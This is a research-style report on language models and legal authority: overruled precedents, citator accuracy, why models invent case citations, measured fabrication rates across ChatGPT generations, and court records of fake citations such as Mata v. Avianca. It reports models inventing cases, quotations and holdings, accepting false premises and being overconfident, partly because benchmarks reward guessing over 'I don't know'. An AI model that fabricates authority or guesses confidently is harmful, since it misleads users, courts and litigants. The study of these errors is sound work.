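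On the second question, GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times and wrongly answered "false" 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, was right 100 times, and was wrong 5 times. Its definite answers were right about 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5. The totals don't show this difference, but it matters to anyone who relies on the answers because an "unknown", like a refusal on the German questions, does less harm than a wrong "false".

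Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cases far more often than it confirmed them, whereas models in the Chinese tests were better at confirming which version of a statute was in force than at naming it. The "unknown" option probably explains much of the difference, so these scores depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

The models did worse on older decisions. GPT-5's accuracy on the open-ended question was 82% when the overruling decision came from 1954 or later, 54% for 1882 to 1953 and 35% for 1810 to 1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35% is 6 correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic terms, different citation conventions and training data that consists mostly of modern legal texts. Another possible cause is that the models learned about famous modern overrulings in training and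 answered partly from memory. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the models always had the opinion.

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of wrong answer:

- **Partial extraction.** In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) the Court overruled two cases, *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*. One answer named only *Gathers*.
- **Confusion.** In *Garland v. Washington* (1914) the Court overruled *Crain v. United States* (1896). One answer named *Rogers v. Peck* (1905), which the Court had merely cited.
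- **Invention.** For the same decision, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, a case from 1925 that the opinion does not mention and could not have mentioned.

If someone used these answers to keep a list of overruled precedents, the first error would leave *Booth* off the list. The second is worse because it would leave off *Crain* and add a case that *Garland* did not overrule. Checking whether the named case appears in the opinion would catch only the third error.

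All five models date from 2025, and there seem to be no published results for 2026 models on the same questions. Newer models did better on the Chinese cases under replaced statutes, so they probably do better on these questions too, but that is a guess.

The test is also easier than real use because the model is given the overruling opinion and doesn't have to find it. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, no opinions and asked whether Supreme Court cases supported or refuted each of 500 everyday statements about the law, or whether the statement rested on an overruled case. GPT-4o got 60.0% right from memory and 57.4% with web search. A program that always answered "supported" would have scored 56%, since 280 of the statements were supported. Only 43 statements rested on overruled cases, so these totals are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o notices overruling.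 Putta and colleagues also note that they could not label rulings that Congress has overridden, so a system could treat such a ruling as current law and still get full marks.

### How reliable are citators?

Lawyers normally rely on citators to find out whether a case has been overruled, rather than searching later opinions themselves. The main American citators are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes the teams of legal editors behind citators.

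A citator puts a colored symbol next to a case, with a phrase explaining it. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) lists some of the meanings in Shepard's. A red hexagon with "overruled in part by" means that the same court has expressly nullified part of the decision. An orange box with a Q means that a later court has questioned whether the case is still valid, perhaps because a legislature overrode it. A yellow triangle covers milder treatment such as "distinguished by". The symbol applies to the whole case, and Vanderbilt University Library warns researchers that the negative treatment may concern a different issue from the one they need. For example, a lawyer may cite *Chevron* only for its Clean Air Act result, which is not the issue that the negative treatment concerns.

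Citators make mistakes too. In 2018 Paul Hellyer published a comparison of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, which LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) reviews. He collected 357 pairs of cases in which at least one service had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative, and read the opinions to check the labels. All three services reported negative treatment in only 53 pairs (15%). Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds.

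Some of the errors were serious. The sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Each service gave at least one of them a milder label, and one service got three wrong. Hellyer also found that such a mistake can spread to the labels of other cases.

The 15% doesn't measure how often citators agree in general, because the sample leaves out every citation that all three services considered harmless, which are presumably the large majority. It also leaves out any negative treatments that all three missed, and nobody knows how many there are.

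Shepard's and KeyCite, the two older services, do much better when a court uses explicit words. For NJLLA's *Three citators*, New Jersey law librarians searched for the phrase "we disapprove" and found 30 cases that a later court had at least partly disapproved. Shepard's flagged 29 of them, KeyCite put a red flag on 27, and BCite gave only 6 a red symbol. By August 2011, BCite had changed seven more to negative.

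The services disagree most about milder treatment. For 116 cases with a yellow flag on KeyCite, Kirschenfeld compared which later case Shepard's and KeyCite each ranked as the most damaging. They picked the same one for 31. He doubts that this is strong evidence about their reliability, partly because Shepard's does not officially pick a "most negative" case. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that results from Westlaw and Lexis overlapped by about 41% in a count presented by Filevine, which sells a competing AI citator.

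Language models could do some of the editors' work. Demir and Canbaz tested four models from 2025 on 239 of Hellyer's pairs. Given the later case, a model had to classify how the court treated the earlier one. With five broad categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at 79.1%. About 65% of the pairs belong to the category for cases that a later court limited or distinguished, so always choosing it would score about 65%. The most important category covers cases that a court has overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated, and Gemini recognized 70% of the 30 examples. With the finer labels that citators use, GPT-5-mini led with 67.7% but recognized only two of the six cases labelled "overruled", though six cases are too few to conclude much.

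One error shows why the task is hard. A claimant read too much into an earlier decision, *Kail v. Heckler*, and the court rejected that reading. The model mistook the rejection for a narrowing of *Kail*.

A free citator would help people and systems without a subscription to the commercial services. WisBlawg's *Is It Still Good Law?* (2025) describes plans by the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court opinions for free, to build one. In early tests, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had recall above 90% and an F1 score above 80% (Free Law Project, 2025). Recall is the share of the relevant cases that a model finds, and F1 combines it with the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. At those minimum scores, more than a quarter of the flagged cases could be flagged wrongly, and the model could miss nearly one relevant case in ten. Free Law Project's *Citator Annotation Updates*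 (2025) reports that experts are now labelling cases in two rounds of review.

Even with a perfect classifier, an AI that checks a precedent against a collection of opinions may miss an overruling because it can't find the later opinion. Demir and Canbaz searched CourtListener, the Free Law Project's public collection, for 329 later opinions from Hellyer's data and retrieved only 239. Some of the opinions were not in the collection, and others had only LexisNexis citation numbers, which are difficult to look up elsewhere.

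## How often do chatbots invent cases and holdings, and are newer models better?

A citator can only help with a case that exists. Language models also cite cases that don't, and the citations look right. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". It has every part of a proper American citation. "F.2d" is the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes opinions of the federal appeals courts. The volume is 995, the opinion supposedly starts on page 348, the relevant passage is on pages 352 and 353, and the brackets give the court and year. But 995 F.2d 348 leads to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

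### Why a model invents citations

Training data contains millions of citations, so a model learns their format well. It can also learn which volumes go with which years, since volume 997 of the same series contains decisions from 1993 too. But no pattern reveals the page on which a particular case begins. A model can learn that only from texts that cite the case, and most cases are cited in few texts.

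Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn this into a mathematical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. (Three of the four work at OpenAI.) Sorting statements into true and false is simpler than generating them, and a language model can be used as a sorter by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. So if no sorter can tell the right page number from the wrong ones, a model that generates page numbers will get them wrong too. Roughly, the model's error rate is at least twice the sorter's. A sorter that can only guess is wrong half the time, which puts the model's error rate near 100% for such facts.

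For facts that follow no pattern, they derive a lower bound on the error rate:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of statements in the training data, and *s* is the share of them that concern something no other statement mentions. *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any of the questions. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data, which ordinary training keeps small. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. An earlier version, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers.

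A model could remember facts that appear only once, but the bound depends on them because their share gives an estimate of how many facts are missing altogether. If 20% of the statements about cases in a large sample concern a case mentioned only once, then roughly 20% of further statements would concern a case that the sample lacks. The model can only guess about those missing cases. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this estimate.

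Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of the form "this case is at this volume and page", and 20 million of them concern a case mentioned nowhere else. Then *s* is 20%. With up to 999 volumes of up to 1,500 pages, each case has about 1.5 million possible wrong answers, so the second term is practically zero. The third term is about 1.5%, so the model will get at least 18.5% of citations wrong, minus δ. With only a million statements and the same *s*, the third term would be 11.8% and the bound would fall to about 8%, minus δ.

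The bound assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data, so people will see fewer errors if they ask mainly about famous cases and more if they ask about obscure ones. It also assumes that the right answer is random, which fits page numbers well but holdings less well, because a model that has learned general contract law can often guess how a contract case came out. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a case is still good law, there is only one wrong answer, so the second term is 2 and the bound is useless.

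It also covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it would have to guess, and developers could in principle teach it to do this in the second stage, when they refine its answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer.

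If a model's citation has a 60% chance of being correct, and a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and answering "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the test instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, which is 9 points for a target of 90%. The same guess then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points on average, so "I don't know" scores higher.

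ChatGPT-5.1 refused none of the German statute questions, as this account predicts. But Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the other scoring rule to see whether it invents less. Their mathematics explains why a model that imitates text must make errors, but their claim that test scoring makes those errors persist remains a plausible hypothesis.

### The first systematic measurements

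In 2023, most of the evidence on invented cases was anecdotal. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 with fourteen kinds of question about real cases. It used 5,000 random cases from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most federal cases start).

The researchers could check answers to nine kinds of question, such as who wrote the opinion, against a database. The other five kinds, such as what the court held, have no ready list of answers, so the researchers took 100 cases from each level of court and asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's output. If the two answers contradicted each other, at least one was wrong. GPT-4 judged whether they did, about as reliably as a human. This method misses every error that a model makes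 twice, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

On questions whose answers were in a database, the error rate was 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5, 72% for PaLM 2 and 88% for Llama 2. The table shows some of GPT-4's error rates. The prompts included three sample questions with answers, except in the last row.

| Question about a random case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
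| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Give a quotation from it | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| When did the Court overrule it? | 73% | not asked | not asked |
| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

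Some of these numbers reflect the design of the question. GPT-4 always named the Supreme Court correctly because the citation in the prompt contained "U.S.", the abbreviation for a series that publishes only that court's opinions. GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing on whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision.

The wording of the prompt could also greatly change the error rate. When asked to quote an appeals court opinion, GPT-4 had an error rate of 0.1% with no sample answers in the prompt and 64% with three. Refusals never count as errors, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 mostly declined until the samples indicated that an answer was expected. If so, the model could avoid inventing quotations, but no longer did when the prompt asked for a quotation in a set form.

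Across all the database questions, the models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. Error rates for the appeals courts varied modestly, from about 68% to 76%. The models did best on the circuits that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and New England, and worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential circuit.

Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the network of citations, a measure of prominence. Error rates dropped sharply above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2. Error rates were lowest for decisions from 1953 to 1969 and highest for the oldest and newest decisions. When the models guessed who wrote an opinion, they tended to name a familiar justice. Llama 2 attributed far too many opinions to Joseph Story, and PaLM 2 to John McLean.

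Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises. They asked for the dissent of a judge who had not dissented, or for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case it never overruled. GPT-4 supplied a nonexistent dissent for 69% of the Supreme Court cases and an overruling year for 53% of the cases that were still law. PaLM 2 accepted the false premise at least 98% of the time. Llama 2 almost never did, but often because it denied that the case or the judge existed. In one version of another test, it denied that any of the real cases existed.

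The models were also poorly calibrated. Dahl and colleagues asked each question ten more times with some randomness, and measured a model's confidence as the share of those answers that agreed with its main one. All the models were overconfident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was right more often than PaLM 2, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

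Developers have since replaced all four models, so the error rates and the ranking are out of date. Some of the patterns have held up better. The theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts higher error rates for obscure cases, and the weakness on recent decisions matches the evidence on amended statutes. Zhang and colleagues' results show that GPT-5 still has difficulty with overruling.

A check by Liu and colleagues suggests that the minimum rates in the last row of the table are well below the true ones. They took 300 of the holdings that the four models had stated, each from a different case, and looked up the cases in Westlaw. Dahl and colleagues' method had classed 115 of the holdings as consistent and 185 as contradictory. Only 42 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent holdings were false. The sample mixes four models and favors consistent answers, so it gives no error rate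 for any one model.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

The longest comparison across model generations also comes from Liu and colleagues. They collected court filings containing invented citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight models. Each model had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In one prompt, a magistrate judge has advised the court not to waive a woman's filing fees. The prompt describes her finances and tells the model to write her objection, citing relevant cases.

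The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues checked them all against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another, as in the grand jury example.

The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations, while the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 invented 1.23%. Later models did worse than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 GPT-4o model is statistically significant (*p* = 0.001).

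The rate fell from 25% to about 1% while nearly all the popular benchmarks still gave no credit for "I don't know", so developers can get it low despite any harm that scoring does. But even a low rate per citation can put invented cases in many documents. The eight models averaged about 11 citations per document. A document of that length has about a 13% chance of containing at least one invented case at a rate of 1.23%, and about a 53% chance at 6.57%. These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster in a few documents, as they probably do, fewer documents are affected, but each of those contains more invented cases.

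Liu and colleagues did not test any explanation for the rise after 2024. They do report that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which matters to them because obscure cases are harder to check. The median real case that GPT-3.5 cited had over 500 citations from other cases, compared with 105 for the GPT-4o model that cited the least famous cases. This shift might also explain the higher rates, because a model that tries to cite obscure cases should invent more of them.

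The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. The GPT-4o models cited the most varied set of cases, and their mid-2024 versions invented the fewest. GPT-3.5 cited landmarks and invented a quarter of its citations. Part of that contrast may come from the median, which leaves out invented cases because they have no citation count. If GPT-3.5 got the landmarks right and failed whenever it tried something more obscure, the median would exclude those failures and make it seem to cite only landmarks.

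Liu and colleagues built the prompts from filings in which an AI had already gone wrong, which may make all eight rates higher than they would be for an average request. But their definition lowers the rates by leaving out real cases that the model described wrongly, so a brief could misstate every holding and still pass this check. The series ends with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has released several models since, so the rise might have continued or reversed.

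### What a missing citation shows

Liu and colleagues needed Westlaw, a subscription service, because CourtListener is incomplete. They also extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener's lookup tool did not find 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of these used the private numbering systems of Westlaw or LexisNexis. Counting every missing citation as invented would therefore overstate how often citations are made up.

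AI systems that check citations can also wrongly report a citation as invented when a database search finds nothing. In Liu and colleagues' test set, 132 correct citations returned nothing on CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 66% of these as invented, GPT-5 reported 25%, and Claude Code, a software agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, reported 11%.

Ovcharov showed how much an incomplete database can distort a published rate of invented citations, and corrected his own earlier paper. He had collected citations of statutes from Ukrainian court decisions, and counted a model's citation as genuine if at least one decision in the collection cited the same article. When the collection held about 467,000 citations, the measured rate of invented citations was 15% to 21% for the four models he tested. Ten weeks later, after routine updates, the collection held 331 million citations from 58 million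 decisions, and the measured rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%.

An official registry of statutes showed that the larger collection was more accurate. Ovcharov looked up 54 different articles that the small collection had flagged in the answers of a fifth system, his own company's, and every one was real. They included six consecutive Customs Code articles on customs offences, and the war crimes articles used in Ukrainian prosecutions since 2022. The larger collection flagged only four citations across the four models' answers. Two had article numbers beyond the end of their codes, including Article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at 1308. One was a real article that no court in the collection had cited, and the last was the Labour Code article that may have been repealed.

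The size of the collection can account for nearly all of the change. If a collection includes each citation with probability *p*, an article that courts have cited *k* times appears in it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The first collection held about 0.15% as many citations as the second. At that rate, an article with 1,000 citations has a 78% chance of appearing, and one with 100 citations has a 14% chance. Ovcharov used the formula behind these figures to draw smaller samples from the large collection. Samples the size of the first collection reproduced the models' original scores to within about 2 percentage points on average. He estimates that a collection would need about 9.6 million citations to bring all four models within 5 points of their true scores, and 54 million to bring them within 2.

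The ranking of the models was no more reliable than the rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with the small collection and third with the large one. With only 100 questions, however, none of the differences between models was statistically significant with either collection. On the small collection, the scores mostly reflected whether a model preferred articles that courts cite often.

The two studies are therefore not equally reliable as measures of anything broader than what each one defined. Liu and colleagues' rates of 1.23% and 6.57% come from checking against both a free database and Westlaw, a commercial one. Real cases missing from both databases are unlikely to account for much of either figure, although Westlaw is incomplete. Rates based on a single free database are less reliable, especially for recent or unpublished decisions.

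### Statutes and cases

Ovcharov's corrected rates are far lower than the 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Akarajaradwong and colleagues similarly found that the strongest models of 2026 invent almost no sections of Thai statutes when they answer from memory.

The kind of authority probably explains most of the difference. A civil code has one or two thousand sections, and courts and commentators cite many of them thousands of times. Few of them are, in Kalai and colleagues' terms, facts that appear only once in the training data. There are millions of court decisions, and most are obscure.

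A model is also less likely to invent a statute section by accident than a case. The Ukrainian Civil Code ends at Article 1308, so a model that picks any number from 1 to 1308 will nearly always cite an article that exists. A model that guesses a case citation has to match a name with a volume and page, and will almost never succeed. The same amount of guessing would therefore produce mostly invented citations in a test of cases and mostly real but wrong ones in a test of statutes. A model that invents almost no sections may still cite many wrong ones.

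Model strength may also matter, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Ovcharov's four models included Amazon's Nova Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are small and cheap, and even they rarely invented an article. For cases, Liu and colleagues tested only the default models given to free users, so their results don't show how often the strongest model of each period invented citations.

The effect of the task is harder to predict. A prompt that asks for a legal document citing relevant cases makes it awkward to answer "I don't know", so a model that knows no case for a point must leave it unsupported or make something up. But a model drafting a document can also choose its own cases and stick to those it knows well. Dahl and colleagues chose the cases at random and asked for their citations, and GPT-4 got 47% of the appeals court citations wrong. Some of the gap between that figure and GPT-4o's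 1.23% is presumably progress, and some must come from the freedom to choose cases.

A model that can choose which cases to cite will pass a citation check if it cites only those it knows well. It can still miss the case that decides whether an act is lawful, which may be an obscure ruling from the court that would hear the dispute.

To separate these effects, a study would have to test the same models on statute questions and case questions, in short answers and in long documents, and check every citation against a nearly complete database. None of the studies above did all of this.

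### Which places the models know better

If errors depend on how much text a model has seen, they should also depend on the place whose law it describes. *Place Matters* compares Los Angeles, London and Sydney using functionalism, a method from comparative law that looks at how different legal systems solve the same practical problem. Directly comparing a model's knowledge of each city's statutes would be unfair, because the statute books differ in size and subject.

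The researchers took 100 problems from posts on a Reddit forum for legal advice, 25 each on housing, employment and family, and 25 on crime and traffic. They removed every hint of the original location and asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to solve each problem for each of the three cities, naming a specific provision and summarizing it. They asked each question ten times and kept the most frequent answer, which gave 900 answers in total. Two lawyers on the team found the provisions online and judged whether the summaries were accurate, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. On the answers both lawyers judged, their agreement was good but not excellent (kappa 0.66).

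One model's answer correctly gave 21 days as the deadline for a Los Angeles landlord to return a deposit, but cited subsection (g)(1) of the relevant section instead of (h)(1). The lawyers called this a minor error. It may reflect outdated law, because inserting a new subsection changes the letters of those that follow. In answer to a question about a Sydney defendant who absconds before his last court date, the model cited a real section of a sentencing act but summarized it as allowing a court to issue an arrest warrant. The section lets offenders apply to the Supreme Court when the parole authority has revoked an order because of false information. The lawyers called this a serious error.

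The error rate varied significantly between cities. The researchers chose three large, rich, English-speaking cities to keep other differences small, and they suspect that the gaps are wider for places whose laws are in languages with less text online. They also cite Moayeri and colleagues, who found that models answer ordinary factual questions, such as a country's population, less accurately for sub-Saharan Africa than for North America.

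The Ukrainian and Thai results are consistent with this. They show that models can cite real sections of statutes in languages with far less online text than English. They are much weaker evidence of whether the summaries are right, which is where the three-city comparison found differences. The models in that comparison are two years old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gaps.

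## What do court records show about false legal authority in use?

Controlled tests measure how often models invent cases. Court records show what happened when people relied on invented cases, starting with the lawsuit that made the problem widely known.

A man sued the airline Avianca for personal injury in a federal court in Manhattan. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, his lawyers researched their reply with ChatGPT because their legal database subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When Avianca's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the man's two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written these too, and they cited more invented cases.

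On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they defended the fake citations instead of correcting them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that appeals courts now repeat his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

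Six weeks before *Mata*, an appeals court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a self-represented man who had cited authorities the court called fictitious. The court thought he might have used ChatGPT.

Some later penalties have been much harsher. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), in the same Manhattan court, 14 of the 60 cases a defense lawyer cited did not exist. He kept filing invented citations after the judge warned him, so she entered a default judgment, and his client lost without a ruling on the merits of the defense.

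### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions about invented legal authority in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether it was a problem. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on false AI-generated material, and he also includes some in which the use of AI was only alleged. The latest total is 2,334 cases, as of 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

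The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, which downloaded Charlotin's list on 12 October 2026, when it had 2,184 entries. The United States accounted for 1,492, or 68%. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially strong because court information is easier to get there, so this share is weak evidence of where people make the most errors.

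People without a lawyer were responsible for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Few cases ended like *Flycatcher*. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587, and a median of $3,000 among the 158 entries that included a sum of money.

People without lawyers make up a larger share of collections elsewhere. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of his British entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers. People without lawyers account for 81% of an Australian collection of 295 cases, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. Lee, a barrister, warns that his figures do not show which group makes errors more often. That would require knowing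 how many filings each group prepares with AI.

The most common type of error depends on whether one counts matters or individual errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that on 19 October the database had 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. LawDistrict, an online legal document service, counted 3,609 individual errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that 53% of these were invented citations, 26% misrepresented cases and 20% false quotations. The two counts are compatible because one brief can contain many errors. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* alone lists ten invented cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation.

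The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first weeks of the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools.

He may be right, but the figures are too recent to show it. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Yet Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database at about 712 on 29 December 2025. So about 230 of the 944, roughly a quarter, were probably added after the year ended. If the third quarter of 2026 is missing a similar share, its true figure is higher than the first quarter's 462.

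The type of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a remark by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. These can remain in a filing after the fake citations are removed. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware on 13 November 2026, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal propositions in the brief (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). Similarly, in the Oregon federal case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), a party deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported. According to Vaquill, the court called that a coverup.

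### Invented authority in judges' own orders

A false citation in a brief does limited damage if the judge looks it up. In at least three American cases, false citations appeared in the judge's own order.

In June 2025 a Georgia appeals panel vacated a trial court's order in favor of a party who had apparently relied on fake AI-generated citations. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes it as the first known ruling of its kind. The trial judge had accepted the fake citations.

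A Mississippi case is more directly about lawfulness, because the court was deciding whether the state could enforce a statute. Teachers and others had challenged the state's restrictions on teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion, and a federal judge issued a temporary order against the law. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited an appeals decision that does not exist, named the wrong parties and attributed sworn declarations to fictitious people. It also quoted passages that are not in the legislation, an error that can lead a judge to block a law over provisions it does not contain.

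In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the district judge explained that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the court should never have published the draft. He called the errors clerical and said they did not affect his core reasoning. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the preliminary injunction and sent the case to a different judge. The panel found that an objective observer might doubt the impartiality of the proceedings. It also accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of ignoring and manipulating the governing law.

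In the third example, an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases.

Three orders are too few to estimate how often judges cite false legal authority. These were discovered because someone challenged the order or investigated the judge. Many trial court orders are never appealed, and a party without a lawyer is less likely to check the judge's citations.

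### Fake cases in real databases

An invented case becomes part of the public record once a judge quotes it. In *Mata*, Judge Castel discussed the fake cases by name and attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American research services, then added the full text of the fake opinion to their databases. They also added links to its citations, which led to more fake cases. Within a few days both services had replaced the text with an image of the document and added a disclaimer.

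Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning above any decision that discusses suspect citations and try to avoid linking those citations. On 5 June 2026 there were 889 such decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. The software still occasionally links an invented case to a real one with the same volume and page number. Lexis is introducing a new label that should prevent this.

These measures seem to have worked for lawyers and judges. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* between 265 and 289 times, depending on the citator. Only one other court had cited "Varghese", in an opinion that disciplined a lawyer for using invented authority.

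The risk to AI systems is harder to judge. Westlaw and Lexis wrote the warnings themselves, so copies of the same opinions in free collections presumably lack them. Retrieval software often splits long documents into passages, so it could return the fake citation without the warning at the top of the opinion. Some automatic checks could also accept invented law. Ovcharov's test of Ukrainian citations, for instance, would pass an invented article if a judge had quoted it to reprimand someone. Both problems are plausible, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often either leads a system to give a false answer.

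Ordinary internet searches can also spread invented cases. In the autumn of 2026 a senior English crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court, and two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer shown during an internet search, according to a report quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

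### Errors that the records miss

Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000.

That figure is of little use as an error rate. Most of the 40 million lawsuits may have involved no AI, and many contain no legal argument. Clio also acknowledges that the 955 include only errors that somebody caught.

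Clio estimates that those lawsuits produced 200 million filings. If one filing in 10,000 was a brief that an AI wrote and nobody checked, there would be 20,000 such briefs. At Liu and colleagues' lowest rate for a ChatGPT model, about 13% of them, or roughly 2,600, would contain an invented case. That is more than twice the number on record. Either people file unchecked AI drafts less often than that, or courts overlook most of the invented cases in them, and the records don't show which.

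Lee's British collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and he stresses that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Where AI was involved, the records rarely identify the system. Of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common name in the rest, but about 30 to 40 entries name products made for lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. The database therefore cannot show whether newer models do better than older ones, or whether a model that invented a case had searched for sources.

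Some errors are also easier to detect than others. According to Hicks, anyone can use a free lookup tool to find that a case doesn't exist, but catching a misstated case means reading it, and catching an overturned one requires a citator. The three types in LawDistrict's count add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for repealed statutes and overruled precedents unless some of them are counted as misrepresented cases.

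Outdated law is unlikely to be that rare, given how often models applied the wrong version of a statute in the German test. Hicks also describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A judge who notices an outdated authority in a brief has little reason to suspect AI, because lawyers cited outdated law long before chatbots existed. The judge will probably apply the current rule, and the decision will not appear on Charlotin's list.

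Mistakes are easiest to catch in court filings, because the opposing side has a strong reason to look for them. When people ask a chatbot what they may lawfully do, usually nobody checks the answer.

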